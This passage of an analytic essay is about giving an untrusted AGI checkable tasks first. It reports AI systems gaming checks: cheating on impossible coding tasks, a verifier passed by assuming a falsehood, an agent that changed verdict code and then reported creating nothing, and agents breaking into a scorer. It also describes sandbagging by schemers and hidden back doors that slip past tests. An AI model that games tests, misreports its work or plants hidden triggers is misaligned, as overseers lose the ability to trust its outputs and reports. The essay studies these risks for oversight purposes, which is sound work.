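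That plan limits what the system can do, while the ordering proposal limits only the tasks that a capable system receives. An AGI working on a proof could still write a persuasive strategy memo or a computer virus if it had the chance. The operator therefore gets the simpler specifications of the plan's early steps, but not the safety that came from the early systems being weak.

Not every checkable task helps with later ones. Of the operator's four jobs, the proof about the encryption protocol doesn't make advice on releasing a language model easier to judge, but the experiment on honesty might. If the aim is to reach the fuzzy tasks safely, she should order the checkable tasks by how much they help with later ones. She should therefore put the experiment first, even though the proof is easier to check.

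A schemer would also have a reason to sandbag on the tasks whose products might later expose it. People disagree about how much such products could achieve, even if the system didn't sandbag.

Checkable tasks can also depend on fuzzy ones. Carlsmith thinks that empirical and conceptual research can each support the other, and he doesn't argue for a particular balance between them. For example, people can't learn much from an experiment on honesty until someone decides what would count as honesty in a language model. The AGI can still get checkable tasks first if people can decide this without its help. Otherwise, it has to help with a fuzzy task before the checkable one.

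An operator can avoid some of this by splitting tasks up. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that allows a task to be delegated only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps dividing it until each part can be verified with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

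Dividing up the release advice might yield several checkable questions, such as how often the model lies on a given test and whether its safeguards stop a given attack. The operator could delegate those early. She would still have to decide which questions matter and how to combine the answers, and the rule doesn't cover parts that can't be divided further.

### The cost of waiting

The case for waiting is strongest when a fuzzy task isn't worth doing yet. By the formula, the operator loses nothing by putting off a task worth −42 today until its value rises. But waiting can do harm that the formula leaves out, because the rest of the world keeps changing in the meantime. In the two-task example, the better check raises the second task's value by 45. If the delay would do more than 45 in harm, the operator should accept the task now, even though its value is negative.

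People may also be able to keep doing the tasks that are hard to check in the meantime. Redwood Research suggests that if AIs were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, humans might make those choices until later AIs could take over. The only loss from waiting would then be however much better the AGI's strategy would have been than the humans', which may be a small difference.

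Redwood Research warns that human labour could quickly become uncompetitive, and estimates that AIs with the ability of top experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times human speed, a system could do two and a half years of research in a month, and the people choosing what it should study next would have only that month to make sense of the results.

The same essay describes outside dangers that continue while an operator works through her list, including foreign adversaries, terrorists and misaligned AIs built by other developers. It treats a developer's lead over its rivals as a limited supply of time, and gives one month and three months as examples of how long the AIs might need to manage the risks. Time spent making the handover safer can't be used for the work that follows. Redwood Research accepts that, in some cases, moving ahead to a level of capability where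 people are less sure of an AI's alignment might reduce the overall risk.

A broader objection is that people will die while developers wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom responds to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds AGI by saying that everyone also dies if nobody does. Superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so delay could mean that more people die, especially the elderly and gravely ill, who have the least time left. His argument is about when to build superintelligence, so it counts against delay in general more than against giving an AGI checkable tasks first. Clinical trials can test a drug that an AGI designs, so drug design would not necessarily come last. The objection is stronger if the best chance of saving those lives depends on advice that nobody can check.

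Putting strategy last has its own drawback. In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considers when work on reducing existential risk does the most good. One factor is course setting. A large effort is hard to redirect once it is under way, so good advice about its direction is more useful early. An operator who spends a year collecting proofs in the wrong area can't recover that year by asking for strategy advice at the end. Another factor, nearsightedness, favours waiting, because plans for a distant problem are more likely to be misguided.

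Someone has to choose the first proofs and experiments, so the operator can't postpone strategy altogether, only the AGI's part in it. The premise about waiting therefore depends on whether people can set the direction well enough until they can trust the AGI's advice, and whether rivals and other dangers leave them time to do it. I don't see how an operator could settle that in general, and I expect careful people to disagree about this premise more than any other.

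### When other criteria should win

Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability as only one of several task characteristics. Others include how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo it, how long the task takes and what it costs. They regard delegation as a trade-off among competing aims. In the illustration, too, a check mostly changes m, and a large enough change in another term can matter more.

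An uncheckable task can come ahead of a checkable one if the possible loss is small enough. Suppose the hospital wants a name for its new database. Nobody can prove that a name is good, but a bad one does very little harm. With L at 10 and no check, the task is worth 8 (good names add 9 on average and bad ones subtract 1), which is more than the 7.9 from the strongly checked task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that short tasks with low stakes and little uncertainty could skip the elaborate procedures, because the overhead might exceed the value of the task.

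A large possible loss can also rule out a task that is perfectly checkable. Suppose the operator asks for a program that breaks into a widely used hospital records system, so that she can warn the company that makes it. She can check the program by testing whether it breaks into an isolated copy. If it does, anyone who steals it can use it against every hospital with that system. A miss rate of zero doesn't help, because the danger comes from a program that works as requested. In the formula, V itself may be negative.

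*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a thought experiment from 2010, describes a hostile genie in a bottle that can communicate only through an automatic filter. The filter could, for example, let through only a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Even a valid proof might contain a coded threat that tricks its reader into giving the genie more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

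The post proposed taking away the genie's choice of proof. The owner would ask a series of genies yes-or-no questions about whether a proof of a certain length or with a certain beginning exists, until the answers revealed the shortest proof they could find. After objections in the comments, the author wrote that the scheme didn't work. The difficulty is still real, because checking that an answer is valid leaves the system free to choose among all the valid answers, and the specification has to rule out the harmful ones.

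Whether a task can be undone can also matter more than how easily it can be checked. A draft staff rota is fuzzy, since reasonable managers would disagree about what is fair, but they can correct it the next day. Deleting the hospital's old database after the move is a crisp task, since it is easy to check that the files are gone, but nobody can undo it. The operator should therefore be willing to try the rota first. She can also keep a copy of the old database for a year, which lowers the loss from any error that the tests missed.

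Urgency matters most when the answer would be useless by the time anyone could check it. If an unknown infection is spreading through the hospital and its specialists don't know what to do, the AGI's advice on which wards to close is useful only tonight, and nobody can verify it by then. The managers might still be right to follow it, especially if they can reopen a ward tomorrow. But an untrusted AGI might exaggerate the emergency to get its advice followed unchecked, so the managers would need evidence of the infection that didn't come from the AGI.

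Finally, a large enough benefit can outweigh a poor check. If a good output were worth 100 instead of 10, the fuzzy task with a miss rate of 0.5 would be worth 39, compared with 7.9 for the checkable one. Advice on where to look for a treatment for a disease that researchers have studied for decades without finding one might be such a case. But a proof of a theorem that nobody needs isn't worth checking, even if the check takes little effort.

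### What the system does while it works

This argument addresses only harm that comes from the output. A system can also do harm before it delivers any output, for example by manipulating the staff who answer its questions or stealing data to use later. Carlsmith says that anyone using a possible schemer has to prevent such actions too.

*Safe plan identification and verification*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, distinguishes outcomes in which a task is fulfilled from plans that fulfil it without bad side effects. An output check usually covers only whether the task is fulfilled. For example, a proof can be correct even if the system broke into another company's computers to find it.

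This harm enters the formula as another term, h, subtracted from the net value. It isn't multiplied by the miss rate, so a better check on the output doesn't reduce it. A 1% chance that the system does 1,000 worth of damage while working makes h equal to 10, which lowers the net value of the strongly checked task from 7.9 to −2.1.

The size of h depends largely on what access the task requires. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks which need little outside information are easier to isolate and to give to less trusted workers. This ranks the operator's four jobs differently from the ease of checking their outputs:

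- The proof needs only a statement of the theorem and a computer with no outside connection.
- The database job may give the AGI access to every patient's record.
- The experiment may require a lot of computing power and permission to train another model, both of which a schemer could use for its own ends.
- The release advice may need only a few documents, but it gives the system a chance to influence the people in charge.

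The operator can sometimes reduce this risk by changing the job. For example, she could have the AGI write the database program using invented records, then run the tested program on the real records herself, on a machine the AGI can't reach.

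## Formal proofs and the limits of a proof checker

Of the operator's four jobs, the proof about the encryption protocol comes closest to having a sound checker. The checker would be a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in an exact formal language. Lean and Isabelle are widely used examples.

### How a kernel checks a proof

A proof assistant includes a lot of software, such as tools that search for proofs automatically, but only a small core, the *kernel*, determines what counts as a theorem. The kernel contains a short list of logical rules and accepts a step only if the rules allow it.

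Take a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose that next(n) means the number after n, so that 1 is next(0), 2 is next(1) and so on, and that two rules define addition:

- a + 0 = a
- a + next(b) = next(a + b)

The proof is then

2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

The first two steps use the second rule, the third step uses the first rule, and the last step follows from what 4 means. Any similar chain ending in 5 would contain a step that breaks the rules. A research proof may need an enormous number of steps, but the kernel checks them all the same way.

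In Isabelle, only the kernel can create a theorem, so a faulty search tool can fail to find a proof but can't produce a false one. Lean's search tools build a complete proof, which the kernel then checks. Like a faulty search tool, an untrusted AGI can't get a false step past a correct kernel, whatever its motives.

A proof checker can't verify proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the proofs' correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

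A formal proof can also be incomplete. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is useful in unfinished work, and add new assumptions. The operator has to confirm that the final version contains no gaps and no assumptions she didn't agree to. AI systems have already exploited such loopholes. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system for generating verified programs, whose model learned to pass the verifier by assuming something false, from which anything can be proved. In AutoVerus, a similar system, filters rejected 12% of proof candidates as unsafe.

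A simple search can find most gaps of this kind. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten research results with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry".

### What a passed check still depends on

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a passed check to mean what it claims. For a proof assistant, it includes:

- **The kernel.** A bug there could let a false step through.
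- **The compiler**, which turns the kernel's source code into a program that runs. Some Lean proofs also save time by running compiled code as part of the proof, which gives the compiler a larger role.
- **The parsers**, which convert the text of a statement into the form that the kernel works on.
- **The specification**, meaning the theorem itself and every definition it uses.

Thousands of people rely on the same kernel and compiler, so there is a fair chance that someone will find a bug in either. But the specification is often new for each job, and no program can check whether it matches what the operator meant.

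Suppose the hospital wants a program that recommends drug doses, and the operator asks for a proof that no recommendation exceeds the daily limit. She explains that the patient's remaining allowance must never be negative. The AGI writes L for the limit and d for the dose, both in whole milligrams, and proves this theorem:

For all natural numbers L and d, L − d ≥ 0.

The proof takes one line, and Lean accepts it. Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that any result below zero becomes 0. With a limit of 5 milligrams and a dose of 8, L − d is therefore 0, and the theorem holds even though the patient has had 3 milligrams too much. The theorem holds for every possible dose, so proving it gives no information about the program. The operator needed a proof that d ≤ L for every dose the program recommends.

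An honest system could easily make this mistake. A saboteur might make it on purpose, because a hospital will probably watch the program less closely if it has a proof. The operator could have caught the mistake by trying the theorem on a case she knew was bad. An 8-milligram dose with a limit of 5 should make the statement false, but it doesn't. The proof's length might also have made her suspicious, since it was only one line and was supposed to show that a whole program was safe.

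The encryption proof has a subtler version of the same problem. Such proofs are usually about a mathematical model of the protocol, which includes a list of things an attacker can do. If the list leaves out timing the server's replies, the theorem can be true even though a real attacker can learn the key that way.

### Letting AI write everything except the specification

If the specification is where human judgement matters, an operator might let AI write everything else. Philipp tried this in his November 2026 paper. AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed only the specifications.

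Many verification tools contain the solvers whose answers these agents' checkers test. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into logical queries and sends them to a solver called z3. Verus accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, which means that the program meets its specification in every case. But z3 has had dozens of bugs that could produce wrong answers, and an AI rewarded for passing Verus has a reason to find one. Philipp's system accepts an answer only if one of its own checkers approves the accompanying certificate.

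For each type of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle and a proof that any checker following it would accept only true claims. Isabelle then generated a slow checker from these. For most types, other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. Once a specification had passed review, software prevented the agents implementing it from changing it. A separate agent reran all the checks from a clean start, and a list recorded everything people still had to trust.

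This appears circular, because the fast checkers rely on Verus, which relies on z3. Philipp avoids the circularity by having the Isabelle checkers, which don't run Verus, also check the answers that z3 gave during the verification.

All 3,726 queries from 20 packages of Rust code passed. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate checker accepted the other 16, which involved a type of arithmetic the first two didn't cover. The whole process took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus had taken to verify the code.

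Philipp also tested a solver for answer-set programming, which searches for combinations of facts that satisfy a set of rules. It couldn't produce a certificate in 322 of 16,015 runs because the format didn't support the chosen options. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 runs, and the other 31 produced no valid proof. These failures leave the user with fewer answers but don't make the accepted ones less reliable.

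Philipp acknowledges that the perfect score on the Rust code shows only that the format covers the code it was built for. The system's own three fast checkers supplied 3,533 of the queries, about 95%. The rest came from 17 small examples, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight that an agent wrote to explore what Verus could do.

The human reviewed about 5,100 lines of specification, compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. But the system also relies on nearly 10,000 lines that no human read, mostly parsers and the programs around them. Instead of reading them, Philipp relied on comparing independent versions or introducing small errors to see whether the tests detected them. One parser had no second version. When a reviewer introduced 18 errors into it, the agents' original tests missed 15, including three that could have made the system accept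 false claims. After the agents added 101 tests, the expanded tests caught all 18.

### Proofs of the wrong problem

Comparing the new checkers with existing tools revealed defects in three other proof checkers and five solvers. All three checkers accepted "proofs" that solvable problems had no solution. One misread numbers that began with a zero. Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026, and the maintainers of two solvers fixed several within three days.

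The most instructive case is a solver called Sundance. Suppose a user assumes that x = 1, withdraws that assumption, and then assumes that x = 2. This is consistent, since only the second assumption remains. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported a contradiction and supplied a proof of it. One of Philipp's verified checkers correctly accepts that proof, because x can't be both 1 and 2. Like the theorem about doses, the proof is valid but addresses a different problem from the one the user posed. A checker can prevent this only by reading the original problem rather than the solver's version of it.

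Philipp's own system had the same weakness for a while. Proving that a query has no solution doesn't show that the query matches the program Verus was meant to verify. The agents therefore wrote a *semantics*, an exact account of what one of Verus's internal languages means, and a validator to check each query against it. The semantics failed four of its six independent reviews, although the validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a complete example in which two parts of the system interpreted the same text differently, and the system validated and certified a false claim.

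Philipp considers this the strongest evidence for his design, because independent reviewers found what the agents' own tests had missed. It also shows how hard specifications are to get right. The semantics had already been through three rounds of review when someone found the worst hole, and they could still contain another despite the two reviews they passed.

Specifications written by people also contain errors. Philipp's reviewers found a misplaced bracket in the published standard that many solvers follow. They also found a passage on floating-point numbers that, read literally, gave different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs.

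### What the planted defects got past

Philipp then planted defects throughout the system to see which ones its safeguards would stop. The table gives the number planted in each class and the number that got through.

| Type of defect | Planted | Passed before fixes | Passed after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificates | 5 | 0 | no fix needed |
| Mismatches between program and query | 39 | 0 | no fix needed |
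| Changes to an approved specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden gaps in proofs | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tests that could never fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdicts from the code that prints the result | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The checkers and the validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the tools that enforce the process rules, which were ordinary code without proofs, let through 14 of 17. A sound checker is little use if something else can change the specification before it runs or the printed verdict afterwards, so an operator has to protect every step from the question to the answer.

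Philipp had first planned to use AI agents as attackers, with instructions to deceive the reviewers, but the agents' safety guardrails blocked the plan or halted it. One agent had already changed the code that prints the verdict, but wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. The agent had been instructed to deceive, so this isn't evidence of scheming, but anyone who relied on its report would have missed the change.

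One possible attack would work even if the safeguards had no flaws. The specification for a certificate checker requires that whatever it accepts is true, but allows it to do other things as well. A checker that secretly copied its input to someone else would still satisfy the theorem. Philipp didn't build such a checker, but he argues that only a person reviewing the specification could prevent this attack.

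The evidence has clear limits. The paper is a preprint by a single author testing his own system. One of that system's agents wrote the catalogue of defects, apart from two from an outside reviewer, and the catalogue could include only attacks that someone had thought of. The perfect results after the fixes come from rerunning the same catalogue. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so their reviews of one another's work weren't fully independent. The safeguards ran under the same computer account as the agents, and Philipp accepts that a determined agent might disable them. The operator of an untrusted AGI should run the final check on a machine the AGI can't reach.

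The trusted base also includes three known bugs in the version of Verus that Philipp used, each of which lets an ordinary program pass with a false claim about itself. The bugs take effect before Verus writes its queries, so Philipp's system would certify those queries as well. His checkers are safe because the Isabelle versions back them up, but a hospital's database program would have no such backup.

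### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

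Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and warns that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors. In August, it had published ten results, all with Lean proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

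OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

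Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but experts had barely started reading, so this isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority, which have no Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

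Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Somebody has to follow every step of such a paper unless there is a Lean proof, in which case a reader who only wants to know whether the result is true can skip the argument and study the formal statement and its definitions.

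Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. This is a small version of the ordering proposal, since readers would have started with machine-checked results. It would also have reduced the risk of people building on a faulty result before anyone noticed the error, as had already happened in two of the withdrawn manuscripts.

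An operator could go further and refuse any proof that the AGI hasn't formalised. An earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, suggests that this might be practical. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If other proofs were similar, formalising and verifying them would add about a fifth to the time. But this is one case, and the hours don't show how much computing power each stage used.

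### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed that a fluid flowing smoothly at first can reach a point where the Navier–Stokes equations break down. Whether this can happen is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published both a written paper and a Lean proof.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean code and finds places where the Lean code proves something different. One is a bound on a function and its derivatives, which measure how quickly it changes. The written proof states that controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input function is enough to control the first m derivatives of a certain result. The Lean proof needs m + 5, so the written proof makes a stronger claim than Lean has checked. In another place, the Lean proof reaches a different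 bound by a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

None of this means that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof if its final statement is the right one. But a mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 bound can't rely on the Lean proof for it, because Lean never checked that bound.

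A smaller example shows how this can happen without any bad intent. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

with a false proof. The proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as setting x = 0 makes clear: the original gives 1 and the factorised version gives −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

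These are individual cases, so they don't show how often AI translations go wrong. Bastounis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that no general method can translate ordinary mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is even harder than deciding whether a program halts. But their argument is about all possible texts, and the operator can send back an ambiguous one, just as she could send back a program that might never halt.

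She can avoid most of the difficulty by settling the formal statement before she asks for the proof. If people she trusts have written the theorem and its definitions in Lean, any complete proof that Lean accepts will do, and it doesn't matter whether the accompanying paper matches it. Only the statement then has to be translated correctly, and it is usually far shorter than the proof. Translating it still takes someone who knows the subject well, and there may be few such people for a new kind of theorem.

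Two claims OpenAI made later, both on 26 October 2026, show how much the choice of reader matters. In the first, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the 1,147-page proof is unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

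The other claim is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how quickly any method can solve problems like the clause puzzles that solvers work on. Three specialists agreed to coordinate the review, and Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version at their request. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis. The kernel can check the proof's steps without them, but few people are better placed to judge whether the theorem in the Lean file is about their hypothesis.

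## Tested code and how tests are gamed

Programmers rarely write a formal proof for a program and usually test it instead. A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. A *test suite* is a collection of tests. For the hospital's database program, one test might move the record of an invented patient with two surnames and check that both surnames arrive.

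When a test suite passes, the operator learns that the program gave the expected results on the tested inputs, on that machine and at that time, but must infer that it will also work on untested inputs. How reliable that inference is depends on how any faults got into the program.

### How many tests it takes to find a fault

Suppose a programmer makes an honest mistake that affects one input in 10,000, and a tester picks inputs at random from the kind the program will meet in use. Each test has a 0.9999 chance of missing the fault, so the chance that the fault survives 10,000 tests is

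0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

The probability that n random tests all miss a fault affecting a share p of inputs is (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 inputs, this probability is about 37% after 10,000 tests, 5% after about 30,000, and 1% after about 46,000. More generally, a program that fails on more than 3 in every n inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing n random tests.

Accidental faults that this kind of testing misses are at least rare in use. If the hospital's staff look up 1,000 records a day, a fault that affects one lookup in 10,000 will appear about once every ten days. Someone will probably report it, and the hospital can tolerate it as long as a single failure does little damage.

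Now suppose the AGI adds a line that shows every patient's record to anyone who types a particular 64-bit number into the search box. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such numbers, so a billion random tests have roughly a one in 18 billion chance of finding the right one. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. This fault affects a far smaller share of inputs than the honest mistake, but whoever knows the number can trigger it whenever they like. Tests are reassuring about accidents if they resemble the inputs the program will later receive, and an attacker can make sure they don't.

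Running more random tests won't fix this, but recording which lines of the program the tests run might. A line that runs only for the secret number would show up as one that no test had reached, and a reviewer could ask what it was for. A careful saboteur would therefore avoid such a line. It could instead build the fault out of ordinary-looking arithmetic that runs on every input and goes wrong on only one, or make the program work correctly until a certain date.

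The operator can avoid sampling when a program has to run only once. After the hospital moves its records, she can compare every record in the old database with its copy in the new one. This would reveal even a single altered record, provided the AGI didn't write the comparison program. She can't do the same for the search box, because nobody knows yet what people will type into it. So an untrusted AGI could reasonably get one-off programs whose results can be checked in full well before it gets programs that stay in use.

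### Back doors that reading the code won't find

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust," Ken Thompson, one of the inventors of the Unix operating system, explained how a back door can stay hidden even from someone who reads the program.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a password that only the compiler's author knows. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it puts both additions into the new copy. The author can then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, because the running compiler will put them back every time. Anyone who reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong. Tests won't help much, since the login program works normally with every other password.

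Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't write themselves. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all software, but an operator can apply it more narrowly to the tools that build and test the AGI's program. Those tools belong to the trusted base, so she should use a compiler that the AGI has never been able to change, and the same goes for the program that runs the tests and reports the results.

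This matters for the order of tasks because a back door in a compiler could spread to everything built with it, including the checkers for later tasks. That makes writing a faster compiler a risky early job, even though its speed is easy to measure and thousands of existing programs can serve as tests. If she does give the AGI that job, she should at least keep a copy of the old compiler and use it for anything sensitive.

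### Tests that reject good code

Tests are often wrong even when nobody is sabotaging them. Some of the best evidence comes from audits of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems for AI systems. Each problem comes from a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the issue description and the old code, but not the tests. It has to write a change that passes the tests for the fix without causing tests that already passed to fail. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

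That review left many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix fails if it uses a different one. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

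Tests like these make an operator discard good work, but they don't lead her to use bad work. The audit was also unlikely to find many tests that accept bad code. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. If a problem's tests were too lenient, o3 would probably have passed them, and the problem wouldn't have been in the audit. The 59.4% is therefore not a rate for the whole benchmark, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how often tests accept bad code.

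OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 as broken.

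This audit did look for lenient tests. The engineers considered them the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%, the largest disagreement in any category. If the engineers are right, the AI-assisted review missed more than half of the tests that could let an incomplete fix through, and an operator should worry most about this kind of miss. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged.

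Models can also pass tests by finding the answer elsewhere. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

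A copied fix may be good code, and an operator might be happy to have it. But it is poor evidence of what the system will do on a new job, where there will be no earlier solution to copy.

### Patches that pass but don't belong

To find out how often tests accept bad code, someone has to examine code that passed. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each pull request, the maintainers decided whether they would accept it.

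Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for that, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

A rejection rate of half is alarming for an operator who relies on tests, but some of the rejected changes weren't faulty, just badly written or inconsistent with the project's conventions, which makes code harder to maintain. Others broke something else in the project or didn't fix the issue at all. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of problems with a change that passed the tests rose a lot, but so did the share where the maintainers found that the passing change didn't properly fix the issue.

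The models in the study came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers were looking for ordinary faults in changes that averaged about 17 lines in the human versions, and a back door in a long program would be much harder to spot.

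### How often models cheat

A model can also game the tests directly by editing them, storing the expected answers, or replacing the difficult part of a program with a placeholder that lets the tests run but does none of the work.

Anthropic measures this by giving models impossible coding tasks, first without and then with an instruction not to cheat. The 45% that Bowkis and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.7 is the rate without that instruction. Two summaries of Anthropic's documentation, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) and *Reward Hacking*, allow a comparison with other models.

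| Model | Cheating rate by default | Cheating rate with an instruction against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The default rate barely differed between models. The instruction reduced cheating in every case, and most with Opus 4.7, but even that model cheated on one attempt in eight. All the figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests each may come from as few as 40 attempts. If so, 37.5% and 45% differ by only three attempts.

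Instructions against cheating don't always reduce it, either. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated 24% of the time by default and 31.6% of the time with the instruction. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction.

Lying about the result is a separate problem. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 did this in 29% of samples, according to *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* (2026). Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a lie. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception reduced the rate for the older GPT-5 on an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. Comparing the 29% with the 45% therefore doesn't show that one developer's models are more honest than the other's.

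Cheating can make a system's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for that model was 270 hours when cheats counted as successes and 11 hours when they didn't. The longer estimate would be unreliable even if the model hadn't cheated, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't think the model is far ahead of its rivals.

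AI agents sometimes target the scorer itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

METR praised OpenAI for using its own monitoring to catch GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and for reporting it openly. Cheating that people can easily see is less worrying than cheating they can't, but a measured cheating rate includes only the cheating that someone noticed, and any unnoticed cheating is counted as a pass.

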